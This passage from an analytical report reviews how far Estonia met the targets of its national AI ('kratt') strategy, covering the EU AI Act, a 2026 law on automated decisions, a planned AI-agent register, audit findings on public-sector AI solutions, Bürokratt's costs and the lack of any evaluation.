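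The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses and sets the strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Because it applies directly in every member state, it left Estonia with much less to regulate than the Ministry of Justice had considered in 2020. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* found in May 2025 that the country still had no separate regulation on developing and using AI. The planned national act was to cover matters such as supervision and penalties. The auditors expected the requirements for new high-risk systems to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The woman who was refused a benefit would still depend mainly on Estonian law for compensation, since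 the AI Act regulates the systems and does not set general rules on damages.

The amendment on automated decisions took another year. The government consulted on a new bill around the end of 2025. In February 2026 the Tartu law faculty objected that the explanatory memorandum did not adequately address the bill's effects on fundamental rights, which had been the Ministry of Justice's own main concern in 2020. Parliament passed the amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act and the Public Information Act on 17 June 2026, six years after the deadline set in the 2019 strategy. The vote was 46 to 7, with 2 abstentions, according to Riigikogu's *Protokoll nr 110* (2026).

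### Registering AI agents

In autumn 2026 the government returned to the idea of a register. A bill backed by the economy minister would let people register AI agents in Estonia to act on their behalf, the business newspaper Деловые ведомости reported in *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). The ministry allowed 12 days for comments, and practitioners, public agencies and lawyers criticised the bill. In November the government nevertheless approved the creation of a code for AI agents, the newspaper reported in *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). The code is meant to show whether a person or their agent acted, and to link the agent's actions to a specific person.

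The expert group had rejected a register as premature, but that objection is much harder to make now that people use agents. The group's own Bürokratt proposal included an assistant that would carry out transactions for its owner, and other parties would need a way to check whom the assistant represents. The government has stayed closer to the group's 2019 advice on personhood. The algorithm in the 2018 debate would have had its own legal status, whereas a registered agent would act in the name of a person.

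## How far the targets were met

### Fifty kratts

The strategy set no target for the number of kratts in public bodies. The best-known goal, 50 kratts in use, came from another government plan, the Digital Agenda 2020, which Estonia's AI Taskforce quoted in its May 2019 report. The expert group also proposed raising the number of institutions that had applied kratts from 10 to 25, and the number of reusable components from zero to five, by the end of 2020. The cabinet left these two goals out of the strategy too, but officials later measured progress against all three.

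Sources give different deadlines for the 50 AI solutions. The expert group wrote "by 2021", which could mean by the start or the end of that year. The Baltic Course's *50 kratt AI solutions to be in use in Estonia by end-2020* and Fourtané's *KrattAI* (2020) both give the end of 2020. Later in 2020, Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, named July 2021 in a keynote that AI for Good's *Hits, misses, and lessons learned* summarises. If the original deadline was the end of 2020, his date gave the government about six more months.

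The number of AI solutions rose quickly. The government's concept paper for Bürokratt, reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Extract from Artificial Intelligence for Estonia*, reported at least 27 as of February 2020. In *Building the next generation e-government*, Velsberg (2022) reported that all three targets had been exceeded, and Velsberg (2023) reported further growth.

| Date | Use cases | Organisations | Reusable components | Source |
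|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4 | – | – | AI for Good |
| May 2019 | 16 | 10 | 0 | Estonia's AI Taskforce |
| February 2020 | at least 27 | – | – | ComplexDiscovery |
| June 2020 | about 30 | – | – | Fourtané |
| Later in 2020 | 47 | – | – | AI for Good |
| May 2022 | over 80 | over 40 | over 20 | Velsberg |
| June 2023 | over 120 | over 40 | over 40 | Velsberg |

By its own count, the government almost certainly reached 50 by the later deadline of July 2021. It may or may not have met the earlier deadline, because these figures do not show exactly when it passed 50. At the time of the 2020 keynote, it was three short and had another 38 projects in development. Unless it retired existing projects, it would have missed the July 2021 deadline only if it finished fewer than three of those 38 in at least six months.

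The goal of five components was probably met on time, since in 2020 Velsberg already listed open-source tools for translation, speech synthesis, text analysis, tagging and speech recognition. The pandemic had delayed two others, for analysing speech and video. It is harder to tell when the target of 25 institutions was met, because the first figure after the baseline of 10 is 40, from early 2022.

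### What the count measures

The government did not always count the same thing. The 16 solutions counted in May 2019 included some that had only "gone into testing", whereas the 47 counted in 2020 were live, and Velsberg listed 38 unfinished projects separately. Together, the two 2020 figures make 85, which is close to the "over 80" reported in 2022. The 2022 figure may mean that agencies had finished nearly everything they had under way in 2020, or it may include unfinished work.

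Officials' wording does not help decide between these readings. In early 2022 e-Estonia's *Data as an Enabler* described "80 projects" at 40 organisations in the public and private sectors, but it also quoted a senior ministry official referring to more than 80 services that use AI. The difference hardly matters for the target of 50, which needed only three more live solutions, but it matters more for the claim that use nearly doubled afterwards.

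Each use case also counts once, however much or little it does. When two Estonian regulators merged and began to share an email address, staff struggled to work out who should answer which message, so the new agency adopted a tool that tags messages by topic. That tool counts as one use case, and so does the system that transcribes the sittings of parliament, with an accuracy close to 95% in some uses. Velsberg argued in the keynote that small applications are often worthwhile, and the email tool makes this plausible. But to know whether its kratts are worth their cost, a government has to measure the time they save as well as count them.

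Both sets of slides give the number of fully automated processes as zero. This can be true only of kratts, not of automated decisions in general, and the same applies to the expert group's similar statement in 2019.

### The auditors' lower figure

The National Audit Office of Estonia used a different method and counted far fewer AI solutions. For an overview published in May 2025, it surveyed 58 public bodies, of which 48 replied. Twenty of these bodies had created AI solutions, and together they were actively using fewer than 30. The government's public catalogue, kratid.ee, listed more than 130 at the time.

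The auditors found that nobody had updated the list for two to three years and that it still included systems agencies had stopped using. Several specialists doubted that some entries were AI, mainly because those systems could not learn. Such programs do not meet the expert group's definition of a kratt, though they may still be useful to the agencies that run them.

The survey figure of 30 is a minimum for the public sector as a whole, not a count of how many of the 130 listed kratts were real. The list covers everything ever developed by 53 organisations, 18 of which were not public authorities, while the survey covered only what a different group was using at the time. It is a minimum because four of the eight kratts given as examples in the expert group's report belonged to bodies missing from the auditors' table of respondents: Statistics Estonia, the Health Insurance Fund, the Police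 and Border Guard Board and the city of Tallinn.

The auditors' wording is also inconsistent. In their summary, they say that the respondents had created about 30 solutions and were still testing most of them, but in the main text they give almost the same number for solutions in active use. If the summary is right, considerably fewer than 30 kratts were in regular use.

The survey also cannot show whether Estonia had 50 working kratts in 2021, because the auditors completed it in December 2024. It would miss a kratt that an agency used in 2021 and abandoned in 2023, and it would include one launched in 2024. The survey is better evidence of how long kratts last. Two of the expert group's examples, the satellite check on mown meadows and the profiling of jobseekers, were still among the solutions that agencies reported five years later.

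### Why projects stall

The auditors found largely the same obstacles that the expert group had described in 2019. Of the 20 bodies that had built AI, 16 named data quality as an obstacle, 13 named funding and 12 named a lack of technical knowledge.

Of all 48 respondents, 38 rated their data as poor or satisfactory. The questionnaire defined "satisfactory" as good enough for certain AI solutions but an obstacle to many projects. A third of the bodies did nothing to assess or improve their data. Doctors were still entering much of the information in patients' records as free text, as in 2019.

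In 2021 the government trained nearly 300 people in data management, according to *Infoühiskonna 2021. a tulemusaruanne* (2022), the performance report for that year by Estonia's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications. The government also set up what AI Watch calls the Data Governance Competence Centre to advise agencies. But training data managers achieves little if their institution has not decided who is responsible for what. The ministry's *Infoühiskonna 2022. a tulemusaruanne* (2023) reported that public bodies still lacked agreed goals, processes, responsibilities and skills for their data.

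Funding was a problem mainly after launch. EU grants paid for most new AI solutions, but agencies could usually not spend them on maintenance and upgrades, which the state budget had to cover. The National Audit Office of Estonia saw the many abandoned entries on the kratid.ee list as partial confirmation of this problem. The strategy had scheduled grant conditions on upkeep, but these cannot help an agency that has no money for upkeep in its own budget. The plan for 2024–2026 provides 60 million euros for AI, with 12 million for creating AI solutions and the rest for supporting work such as research, education and computing.

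Data protection rules held up projects by limiting the use of personal data, both to train a model and to run it. In health care, for example, an institution may use a patient's data only once treatment has begun, unless it has another legal basis. Many organisations also did not know the rules well enough and gave up projects that might have been lawful. More guidance could solve this problem without a change in the law, and the auditors asked the responsible ministry, by then the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, to provide it.

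### Bürokratt in use

Velsberg said in his 2020 keynote that tests of Bürokratt were under way with the police, the border guard and the state portal, so the pilot due that September was roughly on schedule. The product took longer. A team at the ministry and the Information System Authority began developing the base platform in August 2021, and the Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority was the first to use the chatbot, in December 2021. By May 2022 the police and the National Library were also introducing it.

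The National Audit Office of Estonia reported in its 2025 overview that Bürokratt had cost more than six million euros and that ten public bodies were using it. That is over 600,000 euros per body, and the total is at least twelve times the minimum the strategy had set aside for all public-sector pilots in 2019 and 2020. The cost per body will fall if more join, since they can share a platform the state has already paid for. Bürokratt was still the most widely used Estonian-built AI tool in the survey.

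Ten users is still a small number for a service that was meant to be the common point of contact with the state and pass each request to the right agency. That would have dealt with misdirected requests, of which the police alone were receiving over 30,000 a year. The auditors describe a simpler product, a chatbot that an organisation adds to its own website or app. The quality of its answers depends largely on how much work the organisation puts into training it.

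Of the 48 agencies that responded, 35 were using or had used ChatGPT and 17 Microsoft's Copilot. The expert group had expected the state to order kratts from Estonian developers, but by 2024 many officials could get a general-purpose assistant without commissioning one. Most of the bodies that used foreign AI tools had no internal rules for using them safely.

### The other promises

The table below lists the main non-legal promises and what is known about each. "Unknown" means that neither the ministry's performance report for 2021 nor the 2025 overview gives a result. Some of these measures belonged to other ministries or agencies, so a missing result is not evidence that they failed.

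| Promise | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Public online course by April 2020 | Launched in November 2019; number of people who finished it unknown | Done |
| Master's programme in data science by September 2020 | First students admitted in autumn 2020; number of graduates unknown | Done |
| 8 lecturers, 50 master's students and 20 doctoral students in AI | – | Unknown |
| AI innovation hub | – | Unknown |
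| 40 company pilots and 20 products | – | Unknown |
| Chief data officers in the ministries | At least two ministries had a head of data in 2024 | Partly done |
| Research on AI in public administration by December 2021 | Final report in 2022 | Done |
| Pilot of a consent service by June 2020 | First used by a company in December 2021 | Late |
| Road map for shared infrastructure by February 2021 | Still unfinished in December 2024 | Late |
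| Membership of the LUMI supercomputer consortium | Joined in June 2019 | Done |
| Long-term strategy in 2021 | Another two-year plan in 2022; white paper for 2024–2030 | Late |

Most of the measures the government completed had a contract or a budget from the start. The research project, for instance, had funding and a consortium by the time the cabinet adopted the strategy, and it produced a final report (University of Tartu and Cybernetica, 2022). The measures with unknown results mostly depended on later budget decisions or on applications from companies.

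The consent service lets people allow a company to see data that the state holds about them. Its first users were a bank and an electronics shop. When a customer wanted to pay in instalments, the bank could, with their consent, use the tax authority's database to check their ability to pay. The strategy required only a pilot, so the government delivered more than it had promised, but a year and a half after the pilot was due.

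The government has repeatedly postponed its plans for shared AI infrastructure. In 2019 it wanted an analysis and a road map for computing services that all agencies could use. The 2022–2023 plan set a new deadline of September 2023, and the next plan postponed it by another year. At the end of 2024 the work was still at the analysis stage, and the state's IT centre could not say whether it would lead to anything. The delay has probably done limited harm so far, because the agencies' existing systems were sufficient for most of the AI they ran. It would matter more to an agency that wanted to train a large model, since many agencies could not afford the computing power.

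Some indirect evidence about companies comes from an early 2022 e-Estonia article, in which Velsberg said the first strategy had concentrated on the public sector and the next would do more for business. In the same article, Kristi Talving, the ministry's deputy secretary general for business, said AI was still "a completely new concept" for traditional firms. The grants may have helped some developers by then, but they had evidently not brought AI into ordinary Estonian companies.

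The white paper for 2024–2030 gave AI policy a longer time frame. To base that policy on the pilots, as the expert group had wanted, the government needed a record of the pilots' results.

### The missing evaluation

The Government of Estonia had promised to give the e-Estonia Council an annual overview of the strategy's implementation, including any additional spending. The auditors found that the ministry had not prepared any reports on the implementation of its AI strategies, so it is hard to check even whether the promise to invest at least 10 million euros was kept.

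The e-Estonia Council discussed Bürokratt and the planned kratt law at a meeting in 2020. The ministry's performance report for 2021 states that it completed the activities of the 2019–2021 plan and assessed them while preparing the next one, with more than 50 parties taking part. The report lists a few finished projects, such as live subtitles, but doesn't specify which of the plan's 52 lines succeeded. The claim of completion is also overstated, because the plan's infrastructure road map was still missing three years later.

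The same report has dozens of indicators, from internet speeds to cyber incidents, but none for kratts. The closest measure of results is people's satisfaction with the state's digital services, which was 78% in 2020 and 69% in 2021. The ministry changed its method between those years and warned against comparing the two figures. Even a reliable figure would have been weak evidence of AI's effect, because AI was a small part of those services.

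Of the 20 agencies that had built AI, 19 named a lighter workload for staff as one of the main benefits, and nine named lower costs. The auditors, however, concluded that most solutions did not yet offer significant savings, better services or faster decisions. Both could be right, because a tool can spare officials some tedious work without reducing costs or waiting times.

Other countries are in a similar position. Auditors from Estonia and eleven other countries, including France, Israel, Latvia and Switzerland, jointly compared how well prepared governments were for AI. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) found that many of the countries reported productivity gains, but that governments were introducing AI faster than they could prove its effects. Fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget, and all were short of AI experts.

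The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) placed Estonian authorities at "a fairly similar level" to those in the other countries. The comparison is limited because the twelve countries took part by choice and do not include Finland or Denmark, and the Estonian results come from the same 2024 survey. Still, the expert group had hoped that an early start would make Estonia stand out, but by the time of the audit the country had no clear lead over the other eleven.
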